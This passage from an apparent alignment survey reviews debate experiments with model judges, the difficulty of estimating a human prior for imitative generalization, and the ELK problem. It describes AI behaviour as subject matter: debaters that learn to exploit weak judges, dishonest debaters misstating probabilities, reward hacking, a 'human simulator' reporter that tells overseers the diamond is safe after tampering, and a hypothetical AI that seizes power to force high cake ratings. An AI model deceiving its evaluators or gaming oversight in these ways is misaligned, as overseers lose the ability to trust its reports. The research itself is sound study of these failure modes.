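Imitative generalization needs models that imitate human judges. Most experiments with model judges instead use an ordinary language model, weaker than the debaters, to represent a person supervising a stronger AI.

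Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weak language models in place of human judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the study as a comparison of debate, consultancy and direct answering across many tasks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly.

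Later results are similarly mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the stronger judges had little to gain from debate and could lose accuracy.

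Carro and colleagues also instructed the models acting as judges to start from a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models may have been following the instruction to hold the belief, so these results may not reflect how people change their minds.

Judges in panels of identical models tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern. A developer who runs a thousand copies of one model of a human judge would therefore get less protection than a thousand independent judges would provide.

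Rahman and colleagues had better results when they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges. After debates, the simulated judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The higher accuracy is useful for getting correct verdicts, but the gap of about eight points means the model did not imitate the human judges very accurately.

A few researchers have also trained the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite two such studies. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training against a weaker model judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that training through debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback.

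### Asking the experts to agree

Jiang and colleagues suspected that the contest was the problem, since it gives debaters a reason to argue persuasively for wrong answers. In their alternative, *disagreement resolution*, two models work together to find the truth. In each turn, they identify the claim on which their disagreement depends and examine the evidence for it, and each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

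The questions came from three collections of expert-level problems, none of which involved a hidden text. The researchers kept 620 cases where two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no people took part.

| Method | Average accuracy of the judges |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent experts | 57.0% |
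| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

One of the two experts was always right, so picking between them at random would score 50%. These judges did no better than that with the debates. Reading two sets of arguments from experts who never responded to each other worked better than the debates.

Disagreement resolution did best on average, but the judge had almost no effect on the result. The experts ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and in the tests with GPT-4o-mini the judge accepted 605 of their 607 shared answers. Always believing the stronger expert of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution did. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution.

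The experts' confidence, which they could report as 25%, 50% or 75%, would not have helped a judge much either. An expert who always said 75% would have a Brier score of about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The real experts scored roughly 0.1 when right and 0.5 when wrong, so they must have been almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Jiang and colleagues did not report how confident the judges were.

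Both methods assume that the experts are generally honest, and are vulnerable if they are not. Disagreement resolution is therefore a promising way to combine the knowledge of cooperative models, but a poor answer to ELK. Two copies of a human simulator would immediately agree that the diamond is safe, and the judge would accept their answer.

### One claim at a time

Almost all of these experiments measure how well people or models judge a single answer. This is relevant to several steps of imitative generalization, such as deciding what Z implies about one case or settling the last question in a debate over Z. But judging a whole debate is not quite the same as checking one small step. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues that came closer to testing the latter by showing each judge only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments,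 but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing a wider set of beliefs. In one condition, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. For example, someone who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced them that supersonic airliners existed, the second question should be easier.

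These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered about the claim in the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, and it may have, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges could also have been guessing. Both questions also depended on the same simple fact, whereas a Z about memory chips would contain many facts that people have to combine.

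Rahman and colleagues' starting figures give another reason for caution about imitative generalization, which relies on a good general picture to produce good specific answers. Before any discussion, judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 judged about 64% of specific claims correctly, and sceptics about 61%. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult claims, and the judges' general views were on broad questions, such as whether masks work. Even so, the judges with the better general picture were only about three points more accurate.

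None of these studies asked people to judge a whole body of knowledge, and accuracy on single claims doesn't translate easily into accuracy on many. If people judged 20 claims with the 88% accuracy that judges reached in Khan and colleagues' debates, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all 20 right only about 8% of the time.

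## Asking people how plausible a whole body of knowledge is

*Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that using a large Z may be much easier than estimating its prior. Someone who uses Z to answer one question needs only a small part of it. To label a photograph of a husky, for example, they can look up the passages on large, fluffy dogs and skip the ones on greyhounds. But the prior depends on every passage, because a single false sentence makes Z as a whole false.

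### Multiplying near-certainties

The most direct reading of "the probability that Z is true" is the probability that every statement in it is true. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99.9% likely, this probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a million such statements, it is less than one in 10⁴³⁴, a log-probability of about −1,000 nats.

Z can still be a good candidate with a number this small, because most long books contain a mistake somewhere and the search only compares Z with its rivals. Each independent statement that is 99.9% likely lowers Z's log prior by 0.001 nats, so it is worth including if it improves people's predictions over all of D by more than that. A statement that is only 50% likely lowers the log prior by 0.69 nats, so it has to improve predictions much more. The prior should therefore discourage speculation that doesn't improve predictions.

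People tend to overestimate how likely several claims are to all be true. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students watch samples drawn from each of five boxes of marbles. The students' estimates of the chance of getting a certain kind of marble from one box were only three or four percentage points too high on average. Their estimates of the chance of getting certain kinds from two boxes at once were 17 or 18 points too high, and more experience with the boxes didn't reduce this error. In about half of their answers, they rated the combination as more likely than one of the two events alone, which is impossible.

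Most of the students who answered consistently seemed to average the two probabilities, with more weight on the smaller one, instead of multiplying them. If the probabilities are 50% and 80%, the correct answer is 40%, but an average with a weight of 0.8 on the smaller one gives 56%.

Hundreds of studies have found that people overestimate how likely combinations are, though the effect depends on the case. In the best-known example, people read about a woman, Linda, who sounds like a feminist, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people and found the effect again for Linda, but not for another character, James.

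Someone who averaged the probabilities of the 1,000 statements would call Z 99.9% likely instead of 37%. Averaging also removes the penalty for adding doubtful claims. A hundred independent speculations, each 90% likely, have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of all being true, but their average probability is still 90%.

In a second experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, about half of 41 students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the combinations. These students overestimated by eight points on average, and the others by 20. It may therefore be best to have people judge statements one at a time and let a computer combine the results, but this requires information about how the statements depend on each other.

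### Huskies and tomatoes

Geoffrey Irving's 2021 notes, published in 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior*, show why this is hard. Irving lists several statements with almost the same meaning. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, another describes it as very similar to a wolf, and another replaces "large" with "big". The last statement on the list is that tomatoes are usually red.

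Suppose each statement is 90% likely. If one of the husky statements is true, the others almost certainly are too, so their joint probability is still about 0.9. The tomato statement has nothing to do with huskies, so adding it lowers the joint probability to about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A computer that treated every statement as independent would make large mistakes. If a guidebook contained 70 wordings of the husky claim, the computer would give them a joint probability of about 0.0006, which is 7.3 nats too low. In the earlier example, the guidebook that described a wolf-like dog beat the white-pixel rule by only 6.9 nats, so this mistake alone could reverse the result.

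A dishonest debater could make the same mistake on purpose, picking statements that look independent but aren't and using them to argue that a good Z is very unlikely. Irving compares this to lying with statistics.

Sorting the statements into groups, counting each group as one claim and multiplying across the groups would require clear borders between groups, which may not exist. Irving leaves a gap between the husky statements and the tomato statement for others that change gradually from one subject to the other. A model that turns lists of numbers into sentences could write these by moving in small steps from the numbers for a husky sentence to those for the tomato sentence. Each sentence would be closely related to its neighbours and hardly related to those far away.

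*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Bowman and colleagues did almost exactly this with a real model. Neighbouring sentences usually shared a topic and vocabulary, but one path went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If Z contained every sentence on such a path, it would contradict itself and its probability would be zero. Irving suggests that the statements in Z should probably come with their own probabilities. Z could then represent uncertainty, but it would be more complicated to score.

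Without information about how statements are related, their individual probabilities barely constrain the probability that all of them are true. For 1,000 statements at 99.9% each, this joint probability could be anywhere from zero to 99.9%. It is 99.9% if the statements are all wordings of one claim, and zero if exactly one of them is always false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, trace these limits back to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole.

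### Judging small groups of statements

Irving observes that people often deal with complicated questions by choosing a few statements whose connections they can think through. He hopes that something similar could work for Z, and calls this the *n-way assumption*:

P(Z) can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n statements.

If n is 2, for example, people would judge how likely each pair of statements is to be true together, and a computer would work out the rest.

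This works for some things, such as a random walk in which someone chooses each step without regard to how they reached their current position. If we know where they were at noon, also knowing their morning route doesn't help us predict their afternoon. We can therefore calculate the probability of the whole walk from pairs of neighbouring positions. Irving hopes that well-chosen statements could separate the parts of Z in a similar way.

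Suppose 1,000 statements form a chain like this, where the first is 90% likely and each of the others is 99.99% likely if the one before it is true. The probability that they are all true is about 81%. If each statement is also 90% likely on its own, treating them as independent would put that probability at less than one in 10⁴⁵.

But the assumption isn't true in general, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. In a slightly adapted version of its example, each statement is a claim that the roll will be one of two numbers.

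| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The three statements | 1 or 2; 1 or 3; 1 or 4 | 1 or 2; 1 or 3; 2 or 3 |
| Probability of each statement | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of each pair | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first set, a roll of 1 makes all three statements true. In the second, each pair of statements shares one number, but no number appears in all three. Someone who knew only the probabilities of single statements and pairs could not tell the two sets apart. A dishonest debater could cite those probabilities as evidence that all three statements in the second set might be true, although that is impossible.

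Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose 999 statements each depend on a separate coin toss, and one more is true exactly when an even number of the others are false. All 1,000 can be true together, though this is extremely unlikely. If we change "even" to "odd", they can never all be true, but the probability that any given 999 are all true stays the same. Real knowledge probably contains few statements this contrived, so it makes sense to ask how accurate an estimate from small groups could be.

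*Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion* (Linial and Nisan, 1993) proves a result that applies to the chance that at least one statement in Z is false. Suppose Z has n statements and we know the probabilities for every group of up to k of them. If k is well below √n, the best estimate can still be wrong by a factor of roughly n/k² in the worst case. Once k is above √n, the possible error shrinks quickly. For a million statements, knowing the probabilities for every pair could leave an error of about 250,000-fold, and a reliable estimate would need groups of around 1,000. Nobody can think through the connections between 1,000 statements at once, and there would be more than 10³⁴⁰⁰ groups to judge.

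Even this would not be accurate enough for imitative generalization, because its objective uses the logarithm of the probability that Z is *true*. Any large Z almost certainly contains a mistake. If people estimate the chance of a mistake only to within 1%, they can't distinguish a prior of one in 200 from one in 10⁴³⁴.

The calculation may also be too hard. Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the best possible limits from the probabilities of single statements and pairs is *NP-hard*, so a method that stayed fast for large numbers of statements would also give fast solutions to many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Even checking whether such probabilities are consistent is NP-hard.

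These results are about worst cases, and some kinds of knowledge may be much easier. Kaski and colleagues cite a theorem by Barvinok for cases where each statement depends on only a few others. Groups that grow only with the logarithm of the number of statements are then enough for a good estimate of the probability that everything is true, even if that probability is tiny. But the theorem's condition is stricter than that of the Lovász local lemma, and even the lemma allows a 90% likely statement to depend on at most two others. A claim about huskies can depend on hundreds of others that nearly paraphrase it.

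Irving could not find a condition that allows the paraphrases and still makes small groups sufficient. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests studying which kinds of dependence break the assumption. If researchers understood these, they might be able to prevent debaters from exploiting them, or show that there is always a simple reply.

### Cutting Z in half

Rohin Shah thought that an ordinary debate could estimate the prior, and he sketched one in an exchange with Irving. Alice says that Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. She splits Z into halves and gives the first half a probability of 10⁻¹³, and the second half 10⁻¹⁷ if the first is true. Bob accepts her figure for the first half but says the second should be 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total 10⁻²⁴. They then split the second half, and continue until they disagree about a single sentence. If Z has a million sentences, this takes about 20 rounds.

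The splitting is valid however the statements depend on each other, because the probability that two things are both true is always the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The hard step is the last one, when the judge has to decide how likely a single sentence is given everything before it in Z. In Shah's example, Alice gives "a husky is a type of dog" a probability of 0.99, because that would be its probability on its own and nothing else in Z changes it much.

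Irving replied that this seemed to assume that pairs are enough, since the person would only look at one or two statements. Shah disagreed, and saw it as a standard debate in which Z is a long document that both sides can quote. Shah argued that if this were impossible, debates about ordinary questions should be impossible too. Irving answered that people may be able to check debates about some questions but not others. Shah had not worked out the debate in detail. Irving had thought about it for longer and didn't know what it would look like either, which he took as some evidence that no such debate exists, or at least that it would take work to find.

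Shah's protocol should work if the disputed sentence depends on only a few passages, because Bob can quote them. But suppose 10,000 passages each reduce the odds of the sentence being true by 0.1%. Together they reduce the odds by a factor of about 22,000, so a sentence that seemed 99% likely before considering them is less than 1% likely. If Bob quotes ten of these passages, the odds fall by only 1%, and a sensible judge would side with Alice. Bob could show the judge a random sample and explain how many similar passages there are, but the judge would have to reliably recognise effects of 0.1%. As with obfuscated arguments, the honest side can be right but have no decisive evidence to show the judge.

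### Probabilities that add up to too much

The probabilities of all the alternatives have to add up to 1, and ensuring this is called *normalization*. Irving describes how a debater could lie by ignoring it. He imagines a very long loop of statements, each slightly different from the next, and a debate that can cover only a small part of the loop. The dishonest debater gives a high probability to whichever part is being debated.

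For example, suppose Z includes beliefs about when a thief would try to steal the diamond. In a debate about the hour after 3 a.m., the dishonest debater says there is a 30% chance the thief would choose that hour, because the guards are tired. In a debate about the hour after 4 p.m., it also says 30%, because deliveries arrive then. Each answer might seem reasonable on its own, but if the debater gives the same answer for all 24 hours, the probabilities add up to 720% instead of 100%.

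When Irving began his notes, he expected that the best version of imitative generalization might just be debate with cross-examination, because Z would be the network's weights. The loop made him doubt this. To score Z correctly, imitative generalization would have to estimate the total, which debate doesn't do. Developers could sample probabilities from around the loop and train the model to lower them if they were consistently too high. A few random hours would expose the lie about the clock. Sampling would work less well on a loop with trillions of statements if the excess were concentrated in a few places, because a random sample would probably miss them.

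Inconsistency can also involve just two questions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. Government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning that producers respond strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. A model could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another, and give each of them a different answer about supply. Cross-examination about supply could expose the contradiction if both questions came up in the same debate, but ordinary cross-examination can't do this across separate debates.

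In a comment published with Irving's notes, Evan Hubinger suggested letting debaters cross-examine each other across questions, which he calls "cross-examination of the zeroth debater". Bob could ask how Alice's model would have answered a different question before seeing the current one, and show the judge any contradiction. In the clock example, Bob would need only four answers, since four hours at 30% each add up to 120%.

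Hubinger compares this to *AI safety via market making*, a proposal in which one model predicts what a person will come to believe and another, the trader, gives the person information to change that prediction. The trader can also show the person what the first model predicts about other questions. But Hubinger concedes that this can't correct an inconsistency that is too spread out to show to a person. Market making therefore assumes that a short enough summary always exists, which is much like the n-way assumption.

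The result from Kaski and colleagues is a reason to doubt this. One can prove that a list of probabilities for single statements and pairs is consistent by describing a set of possible worlds and how likely each one is, but there may be no comparably short proof that a list is inconsistent. Hubinger's rule would still catch many simple contradictions, like the one about supply, and this alone would make lying harder.

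### Leaving a safety margin

Shah also objected that the n-way assumption is only an approximation, so a sufficiently intelligent debater might eventually find a false argument that exploits the difference. Shah thought researchers could respond by showing that no such arguments exist, by showing that a slightly wrong prior does no harm, or by having people judge larger groups of statements as AI becomes more intelligent.

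Irving preferred a weaker version of the claim that no such arguments exist, though he also accepted that imitative generalization might not work. He compared the problem to rounding errors in computer arithmetic. For some calculations, mathematicians have proved that rounding has no more effect than a tiny change to the input would. No opponent, however intelligent, can find numbers that violate this guarantee. If the error in the n-way assumption also had a known limit, developers could leave a safety margin of that size, which would not have to grow as AI became more intelligent.

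This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence can exploit any approximation, but researchers would first have to prove that such a limit exists. Linial and Nisan show that for arbitrary statements the margin would have to be enormous. A useful guarantee would therefore have to depend on some special feature of real knowledge, and nobody has identified one. Irving would be satisfied if people could settle a vast number of questions and admit uncertainty about the rest.

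In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving wrote that there seem to be two ways to make such a system safe. Either estimates from small groups are close enough to what the model knows that safety margins cover the difference, or something like ELK works and developers can restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. Relying on ELK would be circular, since imitative generalization is supposed to help solve ELK.

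Even a slightly wrong prior can do harm, unless its errors affect every candidate equally and so don't change which one wins. The search picks the Z with the highest total, so it tends to find candidates whose plausibility people have overestimated. And when two candidates fit the data equally well, as with the huskies on snow, the data can't correct a mistake in the prior.

### Comparing two candidates at a time

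In Barnes's procedure from *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, people compare only two Zs at a time, which makes the task easier. The search needs only the ratio of the two priors, so the sum over all possible Zs cancels out. If the two Zs differ by one sentence, people can also focus on that sentence.

People judging a sentence's plausibility still need to know how it relates to the rest of the guidebook. If the guidebook already describes huskies, repeating the description in other words barely lowers the guidebook's log-probability. Adding a claim about tomatoes that is 90% likely lowers it by 0.105 nats, unless the guidebook already implies the claim.

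Comparisons also show which Z people prefer, whereas the search needs to know by how much. A common way to turn choices into scores is to assume that people choose Z over Z′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s − s′)),

where s and s′ are the scores of the two candidates. If 95 out of 100 people choose the wolf-like dog over the white pixels, the fitted difference is 2.9 nats. But each of those 95 people might think the wolf-like dog is a thousand times more plausible, which would be 6.9 nats. The fitted number depends on how often people disagree, and they may disagree rarely or often whatever odds they have in mind.

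If all 100 people choose the wolf-like dog, their choices fit a difference of seven nats almost as well as a difference of 1,000. Developers using imitative generalization would therefore not know whether the human prior was strong enough to outweigh a tiny advantage for the pixel rule on each photograph.

People's choices can also be inconsistent. They might prefer guidebook A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because they notice different things in each comparison. No set of priors fits these choices, but a model trained on them would still give every guidebook a score.

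Comparisons don't prevent people from averaging, either. Suppose someone compares a short Z with a copy that has 100 extra speculations, each independent and 90% likely. Before seeing any data, they should favour the short one by 10.5 nats. Someone who averages might see little difference, and a model trained on that person's choices would learn the same mistake.

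## When the best world model leaves out the things people care about

Christiano and colleagues argue that imitative generalization could fail to solve ELK even if people could judge the prior accurately, the search took little compute, and every debate ended in the right verdict. They consider the method even more speculative than debate or amplification, but assume for the sake of argument that it works and finds the Z that lets people predict best.

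The hope is that this Z would add to what people already know. They would learn how transistors behave but keep their ideas of a diamond and a robber, so they could use what they learned to answer their original questions. But the data can be used to test only predictions of camera footage, and the Z that predicts footage best may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage but not say whether the diamond was there. The human prior would give such a strange Z a low probability, but with enough data even a small advantage in prediction would outweigh the prior.

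### A vault made of particles

Z could describe the vault only as particles. It would give the laws by which they move, the probability of each starting arrangement, and a rule for turning the light that reaches the camera into a picture. With enough computing power, people could use the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions to work out how the particles will move, and so predict the next picture extremely well. But Z would not mention diamonds, and nothing in D would tell people which arrangements of particles count as one.

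People could write their own rule for deciding whether the diamond is there. One rule might be that it is there if about 10²² carbon atoms, roughly the number in a one-carat diamond, form a rigid lattice above the pedestal. Another might be that it is there if the light reaching the camera forms a picture of a diamond. The two rules give the same answer on ordinary nights. After a thief freezes the picture and takes the diamond, the lattice rule gives "no" and the picture rule gives "yes". The lattice rule is the direct translator again, and the picture rule is the human simulator. The forecast of the picture is the same whichever rule people choose.

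Christiano described this danger earlier in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, where the simplest way to translate an AI's model into human terms is to use the video the AI predicts as an intermediate step.

In the particle example, people would choose the lattice rule, because chemists worked out long ago what diamonds are made of. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a mismatch about basic physics, and they accept that it would probably be one of the easier kinds to handle. A model might instead work at a higher level than people do. For example, it might make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

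They worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than human concepts, and people might not recognise them as concepts. Large language models already contain some structures that researchers understand and many that they don't. Those structures they don't understand may be familiar ideas that nobody has identified yet, or they may have no short explanation.

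### A familiar word with a new meaning

The word "diamond" could also remain in Z but refer to something else. Christiano and colleagues consider this as bad as losing the word, or worse if people don't notice.

Suppose that D includes 20 nights on which a thief froze the camera's picture and took the diamond. One Z uses "diamond" in the ordinary sense but doesn't mention frozen pictures. People using it expect to see an empty pedestal, so they give each night's actual footage a probability of 1%. In a rival Z, "the diamond stays" means only that the camera will keep showing a diamond, and people using it give the same footage a probability of 99%. Over the 20 nights, the rival's log-likelihood is about 92 nats higher.

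A better Z would keep the ordinary meaning and also explain how thieves freeze the picture. It could fit the footage just as well, but it needs extra claims, and each one lowers its prior. People would choose it only if they noticed that the competing Z had redefined a word and gave that Z a much lower prior as a result. Otherwise they would adopt the competing Z and, on the night of a theft, report that the diamond had stayed. They would be less likely to suspect the mistake because their forecasts had been so accurate.

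### Recognising the right translation

The builder can reply that the search has already found such a Z, so people only have to understand it. This might take far less work than discovering it themselves, and so avoid the problem of explanations that require more resources than training.

Christiano and colleagues offer an analogy in which aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, a computer to run it on, and the software that turns the results into video of us walking around and talking. Working out the program's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. But now we could run it one step at a time and compare each step with the video. Once somebody found the parts that correspond to people and chairs, the match might be obvious. Christiano and colleagues guess this could take only a few years. If people could recognise the right translation,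 developers might be able to train a reporter to use it.

ARC's version of the Game of Life, where people see only the cell count of each block, shows how this might happen. If someone gave them the rules for individual cells, they could search for a pattern that behaves like the diagonally moving five-cell object they already know. They could then check that when the pattern crosses from one block to the next, the first loses five cells and the second gains five. Each successful check would make a coincidence less likely.

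Still, Christiano and colleagues wanted to describe how people would recognise the right translation for any predictor they were given, rather than just say that people might recognise it. Nobody would have to carry out the procedure, but it should be clear that a team with AI assistants and enough time could. Without such a description, people still have a model that makes great predictions and no reliable way to ask it about the diamond. If they simply search for a reporter whose answers look right, they may get a human simulator.

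This demand is reasonable because a human simulator would pass the same checks. Its five-cell objects also move diagonally and change the counts by five. People would even find its answers more convincing than the correct ones in cases where they would draw the wrong conclusion from the counts.

Christiano and colleagues informally describe what a correct translation should preserve. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI should answer yes, even though nothing in its model stays the same, because people use "the same chair" to explain why the chair still looks as it did. If someone had secretly replaced it with an identical chair, that explanation would be false, so a plain "yes" would be wrong.

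The same approach works for concepts that are partly mistaken. Suppose people blame flu on bad air, and ten guests fall ill after a party. The AI may say that bad air was present if a virus caused the outbreak, since people use those words for whatever usually causes such outbreaks, but it should not say this if someone poisoned the guests.

In the vault example, this means asking whether the picture shows a diamond for the usual reason. This describes the goal well, but people still need a way to find out which reasons a predictor's variables represent. Christiano and colleagues cannot precisely specify what the translation should do, or even why one should exist.

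### Penalising the wrong reporter

If people can't tell which answers are right, they might still be able to tell which *reporter* is right from the way it works. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a *regularizer*, a penalty that depends on the reporter's internal structure or the computation it does. Training would minimise

error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. The direct translator and the human simulator make no errors on the labelled questions, so training would favour whichever has the lower penalty.

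One idea was to penalise complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain everything people believe about how the world works, while a direct translator only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. But these definitions may be very long. In the Game of Life, the translator has to specify the exact pattern of cells for each object, even if the object has a million cells. People who see only the counts can still describe that object by its size and movement. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator may be the simpler reporter, and the penalty would then favour it.

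Limiting computation could fail in a similar way, although Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about it. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer could take a lot of computation, and the training questions may be so easy that the simulator needs little computation to answer them.

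*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for new strategies that drew 197 proposals, explains why several ways of improving the human don't solve the problem. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers help people predict later footage, much as imitative generalization rewards Z. But the human simulator already bases its answers on the predicted footage and describes a world that works as people expect, so its answers may help people predict the footage better than the truth would.

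Another proposal was to collect answers from people who had spent more and more time investigating, and hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. If developers train the reporter on the conclusions people reach after one, two and five years of research, it might learn to give the answers they would reach after ten. If some kind of tampering would take 20 years to understand, that reporter would still say that the diamond was safe. Developers could label each answer with the years of research behind it and then ask for the answer after a million years. But the reporter would have learned how the developers produced the labels, and it might behave badly when given a number that they could never have used.

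When the Alignment Research Center discusses human simulators, it therefore means the limit of what people could conclude with ever better AI assistants. Such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or it might be right about everything, but showing either would take a new argument.

Barnes and Nate Thomas were among those who won prizes for a more gradual approach. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter that differed only slightly from the one before. If the first reporter was honest, the later ones might stay honest, and "diamond" would keep its meaning. But a predictor might begin to use a second way of modelling the world, as different from the first as single cells are from moving objects. An honest reporter would suddenly need a new set of definitions, and adding a human simulator for the new part might be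 simpler.

### Predictors that learn and plan

A capable predictor might identify the objects in the vault and then quickly train a smaller model to predict how they will interact, rather than use one fixed model of the world. That smaller model would have its own latent knowledge. To answer honestly, the reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem for every question, but it could get the same score by training an inner reporter that answers as people would.

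Christiano and colleagues think imitative generalization could help with this. It would search for information that people could use to find and recognise the smaller model. If they had a solution to ELK, they could then apply it directly to the smaller model, and the main reporter would learn to imitate their answers.

They have a similar hope for predictors that plan. Suppose a predictor has a scratchpad and uses an internal model to choose which calculations to do there. Developers could use imitative generalization to search for only the internal model, in a form people can use, and have people do the planning with AI assistants. The internal model may be simpler than the full predictor, which also contains the planning procedure. Developers might then learn what an agent knows without creating the agent, the possibility that first got Christiano interested in ontology mismatch.

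Their "silly example" is Cakey, an AI that developers train to make delicious cakes. It becomes so capable that it seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 out of 10. With imitative generalization, developers would instead search for instructions that let people, with AI help, bake just as well. But the best instructions might be to run a certain physics simulation and trust the result. People could follow them and bake excellent cakes without knowing whether the plan would also harm someone. To find out, they would need to translate the simulation into facts about people, which is the ELK problem again.

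So imitative generalization, which was supposed to help solve ELK, needs a solution to ELK in these plans. That isn't necessarily circular, because imitative generalization would extract the knowledge from a system that learns or plans, and the solution to ELK would translate it. But the translation problem has to be solved first. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether that problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

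Christiano and colleagues also considered combining imitative generalization with regularizers. With a good enough penalty, even a bad reporter might have to translate honestly most of the time and take a shortcut only when that was faster. If people applied the same penalty in imitative generalization, the translation and the shortcuts could be separate pieces of knowledge, and people could discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought they had a less than 50% chance of making the penalties good enough for this.

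### A formal version of the problem

Friedl and colleagues, who proved that training can produce a model that simulates its evaluator, also give ELK a formal definition. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for a model's decisions and for the reward it receives. A solution to ELK is a training strategy whose result can answer questions about the variables in its environment, keeps performing optimally when conditions change, and is honest. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if

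P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′,

where o is what the model observes and P is the probability according to its own picture of the world. An honest answer can therefore be wrong. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest answer but not a true one. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truth coincide for sufficiently capable models whose observations are enough to settle the question.

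The theorems also cover improvements to the human, since the evaluator can be a person with AI assistants, a person who has studied Z, or something that isn't human. A better evaluator leaves fewer cases in which a simulator would mislead people, but training may still produce a simulator if any such cases remain.

In imitative generalization, gaps in Z can also cause people to mislabel training examples. If the model can learn to predict those mistakes, it performs best by simulating the evaluator.

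Evaluators can improve by observing more or by understanding more. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they care about. In another of their examples, a drone sends its operator laser measurements of its surroundings that the operator can't interpret. The operator already has the data and needs a better model, which Z is meant to provide.

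The formula for the evaluator's judgments already treats the evaluator as reasoning with a correct model of the world, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. Under that assumption, the evaluator makes mistakes only because of missing observations. An evaluator who could also see everything the AI sees would reach the same best guess as a sufficiently capable AI, so a model that simulated this evaluator would be honest. Within this framework, a perfect Z and full access to the AI's observations would be enough for honesty.

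However, the framework requires people and the AI to use the same variables. In the particle example, the AI's model assigns no probability to "the diamond is on the pedestal" until someone decides which particles count as a diamond, so the framework's definition of an honest answer doesn't apply. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something missing from one's model, and leave the question to later work.

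### Do models and people share concepts?

How much the counterexample matters in practice depends on whether real models represent the things people care about. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives reasons to think they do, and describes them as ample evidence that people and AI systems converge on similar concepts. Researchers have found much interpretable structure in neural networks, including what seem to be human concepts. Developers can also merge different networks successfully, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

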